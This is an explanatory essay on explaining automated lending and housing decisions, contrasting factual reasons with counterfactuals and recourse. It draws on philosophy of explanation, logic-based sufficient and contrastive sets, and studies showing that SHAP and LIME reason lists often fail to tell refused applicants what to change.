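# Why explaining a decision does not show how to change it: explanation, counterfactuals and automated decisions about people

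## What is the difference between asking why a decision was made and asking what would change it?

When a bank's algorithm turns down a loan application, the applicant can ask why the bank refused her and what would have to be different for it to accept her. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020) begins with a 28-year-old software engineer who wants a mortgage and asks almost exactly these questions. The bank can answer the first question truthfully and still leave her with no idea what to change. A good deal of work in computer science, law and philosophy now deals with that gap and with the kinds of explanation that might close it.

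Lenders were using AI in consumer loan underwriting as early as 1997, when Susan Phillips, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, noted the practice (Barr, 2025). Hiring is often automated too. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection in the UK, explains in *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) that software searches an application for certain words, skills or qualifications and scores it. An application that scores below a set threshold may be rejected before a recruiter reads it. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* suggests that many employers who automate recruitment leave some of these decisions entirely to the software. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) notes that automated decisions are also made in public services, and that the rules requiring companies to explain such decisions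 rest partly on the hope that the explanation will help people get a better outcome.

### A loan rule with two features

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, use a lending rule simple enough to work through by hand. The bank looks at two numbers, the applicant's annual salary and her bank balance, and computes

score = salary + 5 × balance

The bank scores applicants by adding their annual salary to five times their bank balance, and it lends if the score is at least $225,000. An applicant who earns $75,000 a year and has $25,000 in the bank scores $200,000, so the bank turns her down because she is $25,000 short.

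Salary and balance are the features here, meaning the items of information about a person that the model uses. A real credit model uses many more, such as the number of late payments. The whole rule is a classifier, a model that uses a person's features to assign one of a few outcomes, in this case approve or refuse.

On a chart with salary on the horizontal axis and account balance on the vertical axis, every possible applicant is a point. The applicants whose score is exactly $225,000 lie on a straight line between a $225,000 salary with an empty account and no salary with $45,000 saved. That line is the decision boundary, which separates approval from refusal. A model with thirty features also has a decision boundary, but it has too many dimensions to draw and need not be straight.

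The applicant is a little below the line. She would reach it with an extra $5,000 in the bank, an extra $25,000 of salary, or a mixture, such as a salary of $80,000 and a balance of $29,000. There are endless such mixtures, and they require very different amounts of money because the bank counts a dollar saved five times as heavily as a dollar earned.

A factual explanation describes what produced the actual outcome. For this applicant, it could be as detailed as the sum above, in which her salary contributed $75,000, her balance contributed $125,000, and the total fell short. It could also be a single line in a letter stating that the bank based its refusal on her salary and savings. A counterfactual explanation describes which different feature values would have led to another outcome. For this applicant, "If your balance had been $30,000, we would have approved the loan" and "If your salary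 had been $100,000, we would have approved the loan" are both true.

*Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed counterfactuals as a way to explain automated decisions. In its example, a lender tells an applicant that it denied her a loan because her annual income was £30,000, then adds, "If your income had been £45,000, you would have been offered a loan." The first statement is a factual explanation and the second is a counterfactual. Nobody could work out the £45,000 figure from the first statement. The paper's formal definition of a counterfactual, which comes with a method for computing one, also requires every other variable to keep its value, a condition the loan example leaves implicit.

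Recourse is a person's ability to obtain a favourable decision later by changing something within her power. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, tie it to "actionable" inputs, such as income, and note that the lender will keep refusing a person without recourse for as long as it uses the model. Whether an applicant has recourse depends on her situation and the bank's rule. If she can save the $5,000 she needs, she has recourse even if nobody has told her the figure. A counterfactual can be true and still give her no recourse. If the rule also counted age, it might be true that she would have been approved had she been ten years younger, but she could not act on that.

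### What a true reason leaves out

A person can know why she was refused without knowing what would reverse the refusal. If a bank correctly tells an applicant that it refused her because of her salary and savings, she still doesn't know whether she missed by $500 or $50,000, or that the change needed in her savings would be a fifth the size of the change needed in her salary.

Knowing what would change a decision also doesn't fully explain why it was made. If the bank tells an applicant only that a balance of $30,000 would get her approved, she knows one way to get approved but may never learn that her salary counted. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge this limit and do not offer counterfactuals as a way to clarify how a model reaches its decisions internally.

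The gap in the loan example comes entirely from how little the bank discloses. If the bank published its rule, the applicant could work out by hand, in a couple of minutes, what would change the decision. This solution doesn't extend far beyond such simple cases. Wachter and colleagues point out that a modern machine-learning model can contain millions of interdependent variables, which a layperson has little hope of reasoning about, and that companies have reasons to keep their algorithms private, partly to protect trade secrets and partly to stop people from gaming them.

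The sum that ends in $200,000 describes how the rule behaves at the applicant's point on the chart, while a counterfactual describes how it behaves at another point. This difference is easy to miss here because the rule only multiplies and adds, so anyone who has seen the sum and the threshold can work out the result for every other applicant. That isn't possible when a rule has exceptions or several separate grounds for refusal.

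In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V (2026) constructed a case from the US rules on admission to public housing. The applicant family's income is low enough, but its net assets exceed the $100,000 limit and it owns a home it could live in. Either fact alone bars admission. Arunkumar V gave the rules and the application to Gemma-4-12B, a small language model from Google, and asked it to explain the refusal. The model correctly answered that the family's assets exceeded the limit and cited the correct regulation. But if the family brought its assets under the limit and reapplied, it would be refused again because it still owns the home.

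The family is invented, but its trouble comes from the rules. Arunkumar V checked every combination of facts in a simplified, executable version of them and found that at least two separate reasons for refusal applied in 2,204 of the 2,292 combinations that lead to refusal. These are possible combinations of facts, not actual families, so the figures don't estimate how many real applicants are in that position. The family's case seems worse to me than the loan applicant's, because the family knows to the dollar how far it has to go, which she does not, and is still wrong about what will happen.

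Some of the confusion comes from the word "why". Tim Miller reviewed social-science research on explanation and concluded that people who ask "why P?" usually mean "why P rather than Q?". On this reading, a loan applicant who asks why is asking why she was refused rather than accepted, and the natural answer compares her with somebody who got a loan. Karimi and colleagues draw on Miller's work in their survey and rewrite the applicant's questions accordingly. Her question about why becomes "What profile would have led to receiving the loan?", and her question about the future becomes "What actions would have led me to develop this profile?"

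On that reading, a counterfactual explanation is a good answer to "why", and the remaining gap is between knowing which profile would be accepted and knowing how to acquire it. The question about actions is also harder to answer, because it requires knowing how a person's features influence each other as well as how the model treats them. I doubt it matters much which of these we call the answer to "why". A bank can tell an applicant how it used her figures, which figures it would have accepted, or how she could reach those figures, without telling her the other two.

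### What the person wants the explanation for

Whether a person needs to know why a decision was made or what would change it depends on her purpose. Wachter and colleagues set three aims for explanations to individuals: to help her understand why the decision-maker reached a particular decision, to give her grounds to contest it, and to show her what she could change to get the result she wants in future under the current model.

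To understand a refusal, an applicant needs a factual explanation of which features counted and how they led to it. To contest the refusal, they need the figures the bank actually used and a standard by which those figures, or the bank's use of them, could be wrong. To get a different decision in future, they need to know which changes within their reach would lead to approval.

Suppose she really had $32,000 in the bank, but the lender's records missed one of her accounts. With the right figure her score is $235,000, and the refusal was a mistake. She needs to see the $25,000 in her file. Advice to save another $5,000 wouldn't help, because she has already done that. Finding the wrong figure can be hard because the file may be enormous. Wachter and colleagues warn that a person may have to check tens of thousands of stored items for errors if nobody tells her which of them mattered.

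If the $25,000 is correct, she has no error to point to. Wachter and colleagues note that accurate decisions can also be unfavourable, and a person in that position may prefer to change her circumstances and apply again. They thought counterfactuals could serve all three aims, but they were careful about this last one, writing of limited "advice" and putting the word in quotation marks.

Cheon and colleagues distinguish three purposes of US lenders' refusal notices. A notice may reveal that a protected characteristic influenced the decision, which helps against discrimination, that the lender relied on wrong information, which the applicant can then have corrected, or how to get a loan next time. Discrimination and bad data are both grounds for contesting a decision, so this list largely matches the one from 2017, except that it leaves out understanding for its own sake. The same notice can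 serve one purpose well and another badly. If it lists "savings" as a reason, the applicant with the missing account learns which part of her file to check, but the applicant whose file is correct doesn't learn what to aim for.

Some people cannot make any change that would reverse a refusal, which Cheon and colleagues call a fixed prediction. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) argues that lending decisions typically depend on credit history and job status, which applicants generally cannot change, so recourse may not be possible. This is right about a default already on record, but it goes too far as a general claim, because people can pay down debts, find better jobs and add to their bank balances. When a prediction is fixed, even a flawless explanation of why the bank refused someone may not tell her that spending a year saving will not help.

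## Why can a correct explanation leave the way to another outcome unknown?

The family in Arunkumar V's public-housing case failed on two separate grounds, and a correct explanation of one of them didn't help the family. The same thing can happen under a much simpler rule. Suppose a bank refuses every applicant who has a low income or a recent default (a failure to repay a debt). One applicant has both, and the bank truthfully tells her that it refuses everyone with a recent default and that she has one. Once the default drops off her credit file, she applies again, and the bank refuses her because of her income.

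The bank told her nothing false. Whether it also gave her a correct explanation depends on what an explanation is, and philosophers of science have disagreed about that for decades. The bank's answer can count as an explanation on the accounts of Carl Hempel, David Lewis and Peter Lipton, but not on James Woodward's.

### Deductions, causes and contrasts

In the 1940s, Hempel argued that explaining an event means deducing it from true premises, at least one of which is a general law. The bank's answer has this form if its rule stands in for a law of nature. The bank refuses everyone with a recent default, this applicant has a recent default, and therefore the bank refused her. These premises do not determine whether an applicant without a recent default would get the loan.

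A standard philosophical objection to Hempel uses a flagpole and its shadow. The length of the shadow can be deduced from the height of the pole and the angle of the sun, and the deduction explains it. The height of the pole can be deduced from the length of the shadow in the same way, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is that tall. Buijsman (2022), in *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI* (explainable AI), takes the example to show that causes explain, but adds that if a program calculates the heights of flagpoles from their shadows, the shadow does explain the program's output. An explanation of a bank's credit model likewise has to cite what the model responds to, whether or not that affects who repays.

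Lewis, in *Causal Explanation*, proposed that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. His example is a car crash whose causal history includes an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver, a blind corner, an approaching car and the birth of the driver's paternal grandmother. When people argue over "the" cause, Lewis thought, they disagree only about which part of the history matters for their purposes, such as the most remarkable, the most blameworthy or the easiest to put right. He also counted very limited information as explanatory. If someone asks why a CIA agent was in the room when a dignitary dropped dead, "just coincidence" is explanatory because it rules out a plot.

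Lewis didn't think all such information was equally valuable. Still, on his account a bank can explain a refusal by citing a cause that the applicant can do nothing about, much as someone could truthfully explain the crash by citing the driver's bad upbringing. She wants to know about a cause she can put right, but the bank can explain the refusal without mentioning one.

Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, asked why the same cause can satisfy one questioner and not another. A drought may explain why India has a famine this year rather than in other years, while the government's failure to keep food reserves may explain why the famine is in India rather than in some other country. The two questioners have different alternatives in mind, which philosophers call foils. Lipton proposed that an answer must cite a cause that made the difference between the event and the foil. Smith's syphilis explains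 why he, rather than Jones, developed paresis (a brain disease that can follow untreated syphilis) only if Jones did not also have syphilis.

The refused applicant could ask why the bank turned her down and accepted her neighbour. The neighbour must have a good income and no default, since the bank accepts nobody else. If the bank mentions only her default, it has cited a real cause that is absent from the neighbour's case. But her income is another difference, and she won't get the loan until both are gone. Lipton listed several questions that his model left open, including what an explanation must contain when the event and the foil differ in more than one way.

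He also had a theory of why people compare themselves with neighbours. The applicant would really like to know how her own past would have had to differ for her to get the loan. That question runs backwards, from a changed outcome to earlier facts, and it rarely has one answer. If a runner had lost a race that he in fact won, any number of earlier things might have been different. An actual neighbour gives the applicant something definite to compare herself with. It therefore helps to distinguish contrastive from counterfactual explanations, as *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (2024) does, although writers on AI often use the terms interchangeably. The bank's remark about the default answers a "rather than" question without stating what would have happened otherwise.

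### Woodward's objection

Woodward's 2003 definition of explanation, which Buijsman quotes in full, includes such statements. Explaining why a variable has the value it has requires a generalisation that links the variable's values to those of one or more other variables, and a statement of the values those other variables actually have. Both must be at least approximately true, and together they must yield the outcome that occurred. The generalisation must also correctly give a different outcome under at least one intervention, meaning a change to the explaining variables that affects the outcome only through them. Anyone who has such an explanation can therefore answer at least one question of the form "what if things had been different?"

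The bank's answer fails the last requirement. Its generalisation, that the bank refuses everyone with a recent default, gives no outcome for people without one. The bank could add that people without a default get the loan, but that would be false, because it would still refuse this applicant for her low income if she had no default. The bank can pass the test by giving the whole rule, that it refuses anyone with a low income or a recent default, and the fact that she has both. She can then work out that a good income and a clean record would have got her the loan.

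If Woodward is right, a correct explanation always gives at least some information about how to get another outcome. Only answers that fall short of being explanations, such as a deduction from half the rule or one cause picked out of several, can leave this completely unknown.

The disagreement is about whether understanding why something happened includes some grasp of when it would not have happened. Buijsman makes a good case that it does. If we explained a robin-recognising program by listing every picture it labels a robin, the list would predict the labels perfectly but give no reason for any of them. A child who asks why a bird is a robin wants to hear about the red breast, because then she can tell which birds aren't robins. But people call much less than this an explanation every day. If a police officer says that a car crashed because of a bald tyre, most people would say he has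 explained the crash, even though he hasn't stated a generalisation about tyres. Lewis could add that a poor explanation is still an explanation.

The bank's answer is equally true and equally unhelpful to the applicant under either label. But Woodward's test is the more useful standard for a bank, because an answer passes only if she could derive from it a case in which the decision goes the other way.

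An explanation that passes the test may still not help her much, because it needs only one case with a different outcome, which Buijsman points out is a minimal requirement. Baron (2023), in *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding*, gives the example of a woman called Sara who owes 200,000 and applies for a loan. Her debt may be a cause of the refusal even if the model's output would change only at a debt of zero, which she may have no hope of reaching. Baron concludes that people need two lists, one of all the causes of the decision and one of changes they could realistically make. Woodward's objection therefore narrows the gap without closing it, because his kind of explanation always includes some way the outcome would have been different, but not necessarily one open to the person who asked.

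On the same view, a counterfactual explains little on its own. Buijsman compares two remarks about a window broken by a baseball. "If the ball had been slower, the window would not have broken" sounds like an explanation. "If the Earth had had a much greater mass, the window would not have broken" is also true, because the ball would have dropped to the ground first, but it sounds baffling. Listeners can supply the generalisation behind the remark about speed, that glass breaks above a certain impact, but few can supply the one behind the remark about mass. *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little* (2021) gives the example of a Mr Jones, who would have got his loan on a salary of $35,000. For all he knows, his salary made no difference until it reached exactly that figure, or $34,000 would have been enough if he had also enrolled on an MBA.

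Baron is more favourable to counterfactuals and argues that a true one always identifies at least one genuine cause, or group of causes, inside the model. A search for the smallest change can miss other causes. This is compatible with the complaint about Mr Jones's case, in which he has learned that his salary matters but not how it matters.

### When either reason would have been enough

The but-for test is the everyday way to check whether one thing caused another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) states it as "If A had not occurred, C would not have occurred", and names Lewis's theory as the best-known theory based on it.

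The bank would still have refused the applicant without the default, because of her low income, and it would still have refused her with a sufficient income, because of the default. So the test, applied to one feature at a time, counts neither as a cause and leaves the refusal with no cause among the facts about her, which is absurd. Philosophers call such cases overdetermination. Their stock example is a forest fire that starts when lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match, either of which alone would have burned the forest down.

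If the bank's rule instead refused only people who have both a low income and a recent default, the same applicant would still be refused, but either a better income or a clean record would have got her the loan. The but-for test works in this case and gives two causes, her low income and her default.

If the bank writes that it refused her because of her low income and her recent default, she can't tell which of these rules it used, because the explanation is true under both. Under the AND rule she has to deal with only one of the problems, whichever is easier, but under the OR rule she has to deal with both. Scores for how much each feature contributed may not help, because a method such as SHAP can give income and default half the credit each under either rule.

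The proposal to explain decisions by counterfactuals also relies on the but-for test. Wachter and colleagues took the idea from the theory of knowledge, where a fact helps to explain why someone believes something if she would not believe it were the fact false. Suppose the bank "believes" that the applicant is a bad risk. Under the OR rule, it would still believe this if only her default were removed or if only her income were higher, so neither fact passes the test. Their formal definition avoids this problem because it allows a counterfactual to change several variables at once.

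Lewis's account of causal history runs into the same difficulty. He took the causes of an event to be the events on which it depends, directly or through a chain, and this refusal does not depend on either feature by itself. He said that his account of explanation didn't rest on his own theory of causation. But then a bank that cites the default as part of the causal history needs another theory of causation on which the default is a cause.

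In 2005 the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl defined "actual causation", meaning what caused a particular event. Under their definition, a feature can be a cause even if changing it alone would not change the outcome, provided that the outcome would depend on it in some suitably chosen variation of the situation. To test the applicant's income, they would set her default to "none", leave it there and ask again whether she would have been refused but for her low income. She would not, so her income counts as a cause. To avoid counting too many features as causes, the definition also requires that the refusal still occur with the default gone and her income still low, which it does. By the same steps, the default is a cause too.

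Halpern published a revised definition in 2015 that allows the other variables to be held only at their actual values. Under this definition, neither feature is a cause by itself, because the other would still produce a refusal. The cause is the pair, and each feature is part of it. Someone who wants to know whether her default counted against her may prefer the 2005 definition, but the 2015 one is more useful to someone who wants to know what to change, because it identifies both features together.

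Baron reaches the same result using Woodward's account of causation, in which one variable is a direct cause of another if some possible change to the first changes the second while everything else stays fixed. Baron holds everything else at its actual values and applies the test first to single features and then to groups. Under the OR rule, Baron's list of causes for the applicant would include income and default as parts of a single cause, and no other causes. Under the AND rule, it would include each as a cause on its own. The applicant could therefore tell from the list which rule had been applied to her.

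Baron's definition of a part of a cause is too broad, because it covers any feature that isn't a cause by itself but is one together with others. Under the AND rule, changing the applicant's income and shoe size together would reverse the decision, so her shoe size would count as part of a cause. Halpern's definition excludes it by requiring that nothing in the group be superfluous.

### From reasons for a refusal to what must change

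Researchers who apply logic to machine learning have used two kinds of set to work out exactly how the reasons for a decision relate to the changes that would reverse it. A sufficient reason is a set of a person's feature values that guarantees the outcome whatever her other features are. A contrastive set is a set of features that could be changed to give another outcome while all the others stay the same. Both kinds must be minimal, meaning that they no longer work if any feature is left out. A sufficient reason is close to a Hempel-style explanation without unnecessary premises, except that the model's behaviour takes the place of a law.

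Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *From Contrastive to Abductive Explanations and Back Again*, proved that the sufficient reasons and the contrastive sets determine each other. A hitting set for a collection of sets contains at least one member of each set, and it is minimal if every member is needed. They showed that the contrastive sets are the minimal hitting sets of the sufficient reasons, and that the sufficient reasons are the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive sets. They derived this from Raymond Reiter's work in the 1980s on diagnosing faults. For the applicant with a low income and a default, the two rules give the following.

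| The bank refuses people with | Sufficient reasons | Contrastive sets |
|---|---|---|
| low income OR recent default | {income}; {default} | {income, default} |
| low income AND recent default | {income, default} | {income}; {default} |

Under the OR rule, a set that hits both {income} and {default} must contain both features, so the only contrastive set is {income, default}. Conversely, the smallest sets that hit {income, default} are {income} and {default}, which are the two sufficient reasons. Under the AND rule, {income, default} is the only sufficient reason, and {income} and {default} are the contrastive sets.

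If the applicant changes some of her features but leaves one sufficient reason for the refusal intact, she will still be refused, because that reason guarantees a refusal whatever the rest of her file contains. If she changes at least one feature in every sufficient reason, the features she left alone contain no sufficient reason, so they can't guarantee a refusal. Some values of the features she changed must therefore lead to another outcome.

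Under a slightly more complex rule, one true reason can mislead an applicant. Suppose a bank refuses people who have a recent default, and also people whose income and savings are both low. There are two sufficient reasons for refusing an applicant with all three problems, {default} and {income, savings}. The bank truthfully cites her low income and savings, which are enough for a refusal on their own. She finds a better-paid job, but the bank refuses her again because of the default, which it never mentioned. The contrastive sets are {default, income} and {default, savings}, so her new job would have been enough if she had also cleared the default.

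Knowing one sufficient reason still helps a person who wants a different outcome. Every contrastive set contains something from every sufficient reason, so she knows she will have to change at least one item in the reason she has, though not which item or what else has to change. If changing one feature alone would be enough, that feature appears in every sufficient reason, including the one she has. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) adds that a feature belongs to some sufficient reason exactly when it belongs to some contrastive set, so she can ignore any feature that appears in no sufficient reason.

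Sufficient reasons are also more useful to people who already have what they want. Beckers (2022) argues in *Causal Explanations and XAI* that sufficient and counterfactual explanations guide action in different circumstances. Under the OR rule, the only sufficient reason for a borrower's acceptance is her good income together with her clean record, so she knows to keep both if she wants another loan.

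How much a single reason leaves out depends on the model. Ignatiev and colleagues trained models made of many small decision trees on public datasets and listed every sufficient reason and every contrastive set for each person. In a set of German credit records that classifies 1,000 people as good or bad risks, each person had an average of 59.2 sufficient reasons, with about 7.5 features each, and 66.8 contrastive sets, with about 3.6 features each. For loans from the Lending Club website, the averages were 1.8 sufficient reasons and 2.0 contrastive sets. These averages include both favourable and unfavourable predictions. One sufficient reason often gives a Lending Club applicant most of the explanation, while an applicant in the German data typically receives one of about sixty.

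Computing the full list for one person took 17 seconds on average in the German data and 193 seconds at worst. A lender could wait that long, but few applicants would read sixty reasons with seven or eight features in each. They may not need to, because a bank can find which features would have to change without first establishing a reason for its refusal. Ignatiev and colleagues point out that finding one such contrastive set takes fewer calls to the logic solver than finding one sufficient reason.

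Even the complete list shows only which features have to change. The definition in *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021) lets the features in a contrastive set take "some arbitrary value", and the set doesn't include the value that works. The applicant with a $75,000 salary and $25,000 in the bank was refused under the salary-and-balance rule. Neither figure alone guarantees a refusal, so her only sufficient reason contains both, and {salary} and {balance} are each contrastive sets. She learns that changing one of them can be enough, but not how large the change has to be.

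The sets also depend on which values the analysis allows. If the bank ignored any savings above $29,000, the most she could score on her present salary would be $220,000 ($75,000 plus $145,000), which is $5,000 below the threshold. Her salary alone would then guarantee a refusal, and {balance} would no longer be a contrastive set.

Some explanation methods give specific values but still leave some outcomes unknown. Buijsman describes the output of one of them, LORE, for a clerk under 26 with an income of 800 and no car. It gives a rule under which the lender denies people like him, and a counterfactual in which he gets the loan with an income above 900. The rule and the counterfactual don't show whether he would get the loan with an income of 850.

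When a model has more than two outcomes, the theorem is limited because it concerns the features that must change to get any different decision, not a particular one. If a bank can accept, refuse or refer an application to a loan officer, a refused applicant who changes every feature in a contrastive set may still get a referral rather than an acceptance. Ignatiev and colleagues show how to search for changes that lead to a chosen outcome, but their duality doesn't extend to those sets of changes.

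A contrastive set also does not show what a person can do to change the outcome. The set {default, income} is the same for an applicant who can repay the old debt next month and for one who must wait years for it to drop off her file. It also treats the two features as if an applicant could change them separately. A new job that raises her income may also shorten her time with her current employer, and working out such side effects requires both the bank's rule and a causal model of her circumstances.

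## Do lists of the most important factors show a refused person what to change?

A contrastive set lists features that a refused applicant would have to change to get another outcome. US lenders also list features in the letter they send after a refusal, where the law calls them principal reasons, but lenders choose them differently. Cheon and colleagues report that lenders typically use a feature attribution method such as SHAP or LIME to score how much each feature contributed to the refusal, then put the top-scoring features in the letter. An applicant who takes the list as advice may spend a year working on something that won't get her the loan.

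### How LIME and SHAP score features

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which explains one prediction of any classifier without looking inside it. To explain a refusal, LIME makes thousands of variants of the applicant's file by altering entries at random and runs each variant through the classifier. It gives each variant a weight that shrinks as the variant gets less like the real file. It then looks for a simple weighted sum of a few features that reproduces the classifier's outputs as closely as possible, by minimising

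total error = sum over variants of closeness × (classifier's output − simple sum's output)²

The coefficients in the simple sum are the feature scores. They describe the classifier only near this applicant, since distant variants barely count.

The method was meant to help people judge whether to trust a prediction. In one example from the paper, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME shows that sneezing and a headache counted towards the prediction and the absence of fatigue counted against it. A doctor can then decide whether the prediction makes sense. In another, a classifier that sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either topic.

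*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP, which adapts a formula from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its players. SHAP starts from a baseline, the model's average output for a comparison group. It then reveals the applicant's features one at a time and records how far each one moves the output. Because the order can matter, SHAP averages each feature's effect over all possible orders.

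This averaging is why SHAP can give low income and default the same scores under the two rules. Suppose the baseline is one person with a good income and a clean record, and a refusal counts as 1 and an acceptance as 0. If the bank refuses anyone with either problem, the first feature SHAP reveals moves the output from 0 to 1, and the second adds nothing. If the bank refuses only people with both, the second feature moves the output instead. Averaged over the two orders, income and default each score one half under both rules.

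SHAP scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the applicant and the baseline, a property Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. They proved that SHAP's formula is the only one with this property that also gives absent features a score of zero and never lowers a feature's score when the model changes to make that feature contribute more.

### Two comparison groups, two reasons

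For a rule that only multiplies and adds, and for features that vary independently, the SHAP formula reduces to

score of a feature = weight × (applicant's value − average value)

Suppose a bank lends when an applicant's salary plus five times her bank balance reaches $225,000. An applicant with a $75,000 salary and a $25,000 balance reaches only $200,000 and is refused. If the average applicant earns $95,000 and has a balance of $23,000, her salary scores 1 × (75,000 − 95,000) = −20,000 and her balance scores 5 × (25,000 − 23,000) = +10,000. A refusal letter based on these scores would give her salary as the only reason, because her balance counted in her favour. Yet an extra $5,000 in the bank would get her the loan.

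If she took the letter as advice and raised her salary to the average of $95,000, her total would be $220,000 and the bank would refuse her again. The two scores add up to −10,000, which is how far she falls below the average applicant's total of $210,000. That total is also too low for a loan in this invented population. The scores don't show that she is $25,000 short of the threshold.

If the average salary were instead $70,000 and the average balance $30,000, her salary would score +5,000 and her balance −25,000, so the letter would give her balance as the only reason. The list would then point to the smaller change, but only by luck, since her file and the bank's rule are the same as before.

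Lenders can choose the comparison group. Regulation B, the US rule that governs these notices, describes comparisons with applicants at or slightly above the passing score and with all applicants. Sudjianto and Burakov's *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) shows that the largest factor can change even when both comparison groups are made up of applicants who passed. In a simulation, an applicant had a recent serious delinquency (a badly overdue debt) and was using 53% of the available revolving credit, such as credit cards. Delinquency contributed most to the gap in scores when this applicant was compared with a broad sample of applicants who had only just passed. Revolving credit contributed most when the comparison group was passing applicants with more similar delinquency histories, who used 27% of their credit on average.

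### What refused borrowers could have changed

The averages in the salary example are invented, so they can't show how often a letter would mislead real applicants. Cheon and colleagues estimated this on credit data by scoring features differently. For each feature, they worked out every value a person could move it to, along with any knock-on changes to other features. They call the resulting possible files the feature's reachable set. The feature's responsiveness score is the share of those files that the model would approve. A score of 0 means that no possible change to that feature alone would lead to approval, and a score of 1 means that every possible change would.

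The worked example is a 24-year-old with three existing loans and no guarantor. She could cut her loans to two, one or none. The invented model would approve her with two or none but not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Finding a guarantor would always get her approved, so that feature scores 1. Age scores 0 because she can't change it. The method also accounts for links between features. For example, a person can't add five years to her account history without getting five years older.

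Cheon and colleagues interpret the score as the probability that a random change to the feature succeeds, which suits letters that name a feature without saying how much to change it. But applicants don't make random changes, and the probability depends on which values count as possible. In one of their experiments, monthly income could go up to about $3 million. If an applicant needed an income above $6,000 a month, a value drawn evenly from that range would succeed more than 99% of the time, even if she had little chance of a raise. The score is most informative when it is 0, because then no change to that feature alone, among the values counted as possible, would succeed.

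They ran their main experiments on three public datasets: 5,842 applications for home equity lines of credit (HELOC), which are loans secured on a house; the 1,000 German credit records; and 120,268 borrowers from a competition called Give Me Some Credit. On each dataset they trained logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the features into a probability, and random forests and XGBoost, which combine many decision trees. They cut continuous features into bands, such as a monthly income of at least $5,000, so that they could check every reachable file.

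The table gives, in order, the percentages of refused people who had a fixed prediction, who could succeed by changing one feature, and who had to change several.

| Dataset | Logistic regression | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 22.2 / 41.0 / 36.8 | 31.3 / 31.7 / 37.0 | 53.1 / 25.3 / 21.6 |
| German credit | 7.4 / 74.2 / 18.3 | 28.6 / 48.0 / 23.4 | 11.8 / 68.2 / 20.0 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 15.6 / 72.4 / 12.0 | 0.2 / 93.2 / 6.6 | 11.5 / 76.0 / 12.5 |

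The three HELOC models were almost equally good at ranking borrowers who would repay above those who wouldn't. On people they hadn't seen in training, they scored 0.788, 0.790 and 0.785, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A lender comparing only these scores would not see that XGBoost gave fixed predictions to more than twice as large a share of the people it refused as logistic regression did.

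Cheon and colleagues then listed the top four features for each refused person, since US guidance recommends giving at most four reasons. With logistic regression on the HELOC data, 77.3% of SHAP's lists and 92.7% of LIME's contained no feature that the person could have changed on its own to get the loan. The next table gives these failure rates for logistic regression on all three datasets. It also gives the rates when they dropped features that nobody can change, such as age, before picking the top four. The last column gives the share of refused people whom no single change could have helped, which is the lowest possible failure rate for any list.

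| Dataset | SHAP | SHAP, changeable features only | LIME | LIME, changeable features only | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 77.3% | 70.3% | 92.7% | 76.8% | 59.0% |
| German credit | 100.0% | 65.1% | 91.7% | 59.4% | 25.8% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 46.8% | 33.1% | 65.5% | 56.0% | 27.6% |

Most of the 77.3% therefore results from the model or the applicant's situation, and better scores wouldn't have reduced it. SHAP missed an available single change for only 18.3% of refused people in the HELOC data, against 33.7% for LIME. The measure is also a little strict, because it counts a list as a failure even if it names exactly the two features that a person would have to change together. But these reasons don't explain SHAP's results on the German data, where about three-quarters of the refused people could have succeeded with one change and none of SHAP's lists included such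 a change. Applicants could change only 9 of the 36 features in that dataset.

Dropping the unchangeable features helped everywhere in the table, but most of the problem remained on the HELOC data. A person may be able to change a feature and still not get the loan. After filtering, only 0.2% of SHAP's HELOC lists consisted entirely of features that would each have been enough, if changed alone, to get the person the loan. Lists built from responsiveness scores reach 100% on that measure, but only because they leave out every feature that scores 0. These lists had 2.3 features on average, and the 59% of refused people whom no single change could help got no list.

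### When no change would help, or only an odd one

Fixed predictions can result from a sensible attempt to make a model accurate. Cheon and colleagues give an example with two features, whether a person is at least 60 and whether she has at least $60,000 in savings. Among younger people with those savings, 30 repaid and 10 didn't, so the most accurate model approves them. Among older people with the same savings, 10 repaid and 30 didn't, so it refuses them. It also refuses everyone with less saved. An applicant who is 60 or older can therefore save as much as she likes without affecting the decision, and a letter that mentioned her savings would lead her to pursue a loan she couldn't get.

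SHAP produced lists of this kind in the HELOC experiment. For one person with a fixed prediction, it listed the average age of her credit accounts and the share of her revolving credit in use, which both look like things she could change. Cheon and colleagues suggest that lenders could withhold the explanation in such cases and alert the model's developers or a regulator. The alert is a good idea, but withholding the reasons would hurt anyone whose file contains a mistake, because her prediction is fixed only for the figures on record and might change if they were corrected.

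Whether a prediction counts as fixed also depends on assumptions about what people can change. Cheon and colleagues call their assumptions indisputable, but for the German data they treated the size and length of the loan as unchangeable. Many applicants could ask for a smaller loan, so some of those predictions may not be fixed in practice. Researchers can also wrongly count a prediction as changeable, because a person may face limits they don't know about, such as an illness that stops her from earning more.

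Two later papers extend these checks. *Responsiveness Verification* (2025) uses sampling to estimate how a model's predictions respond to changes. The method works on any dataset and requires only the ability to run the model. *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions* (2025) searches for whole regions of feature values in which everyone gets a fixed prediction. Before anyone in such a region applies, a lender could use this search to identify people the model would refuse whatever they changed, while checking individual files covers only people already in the data.

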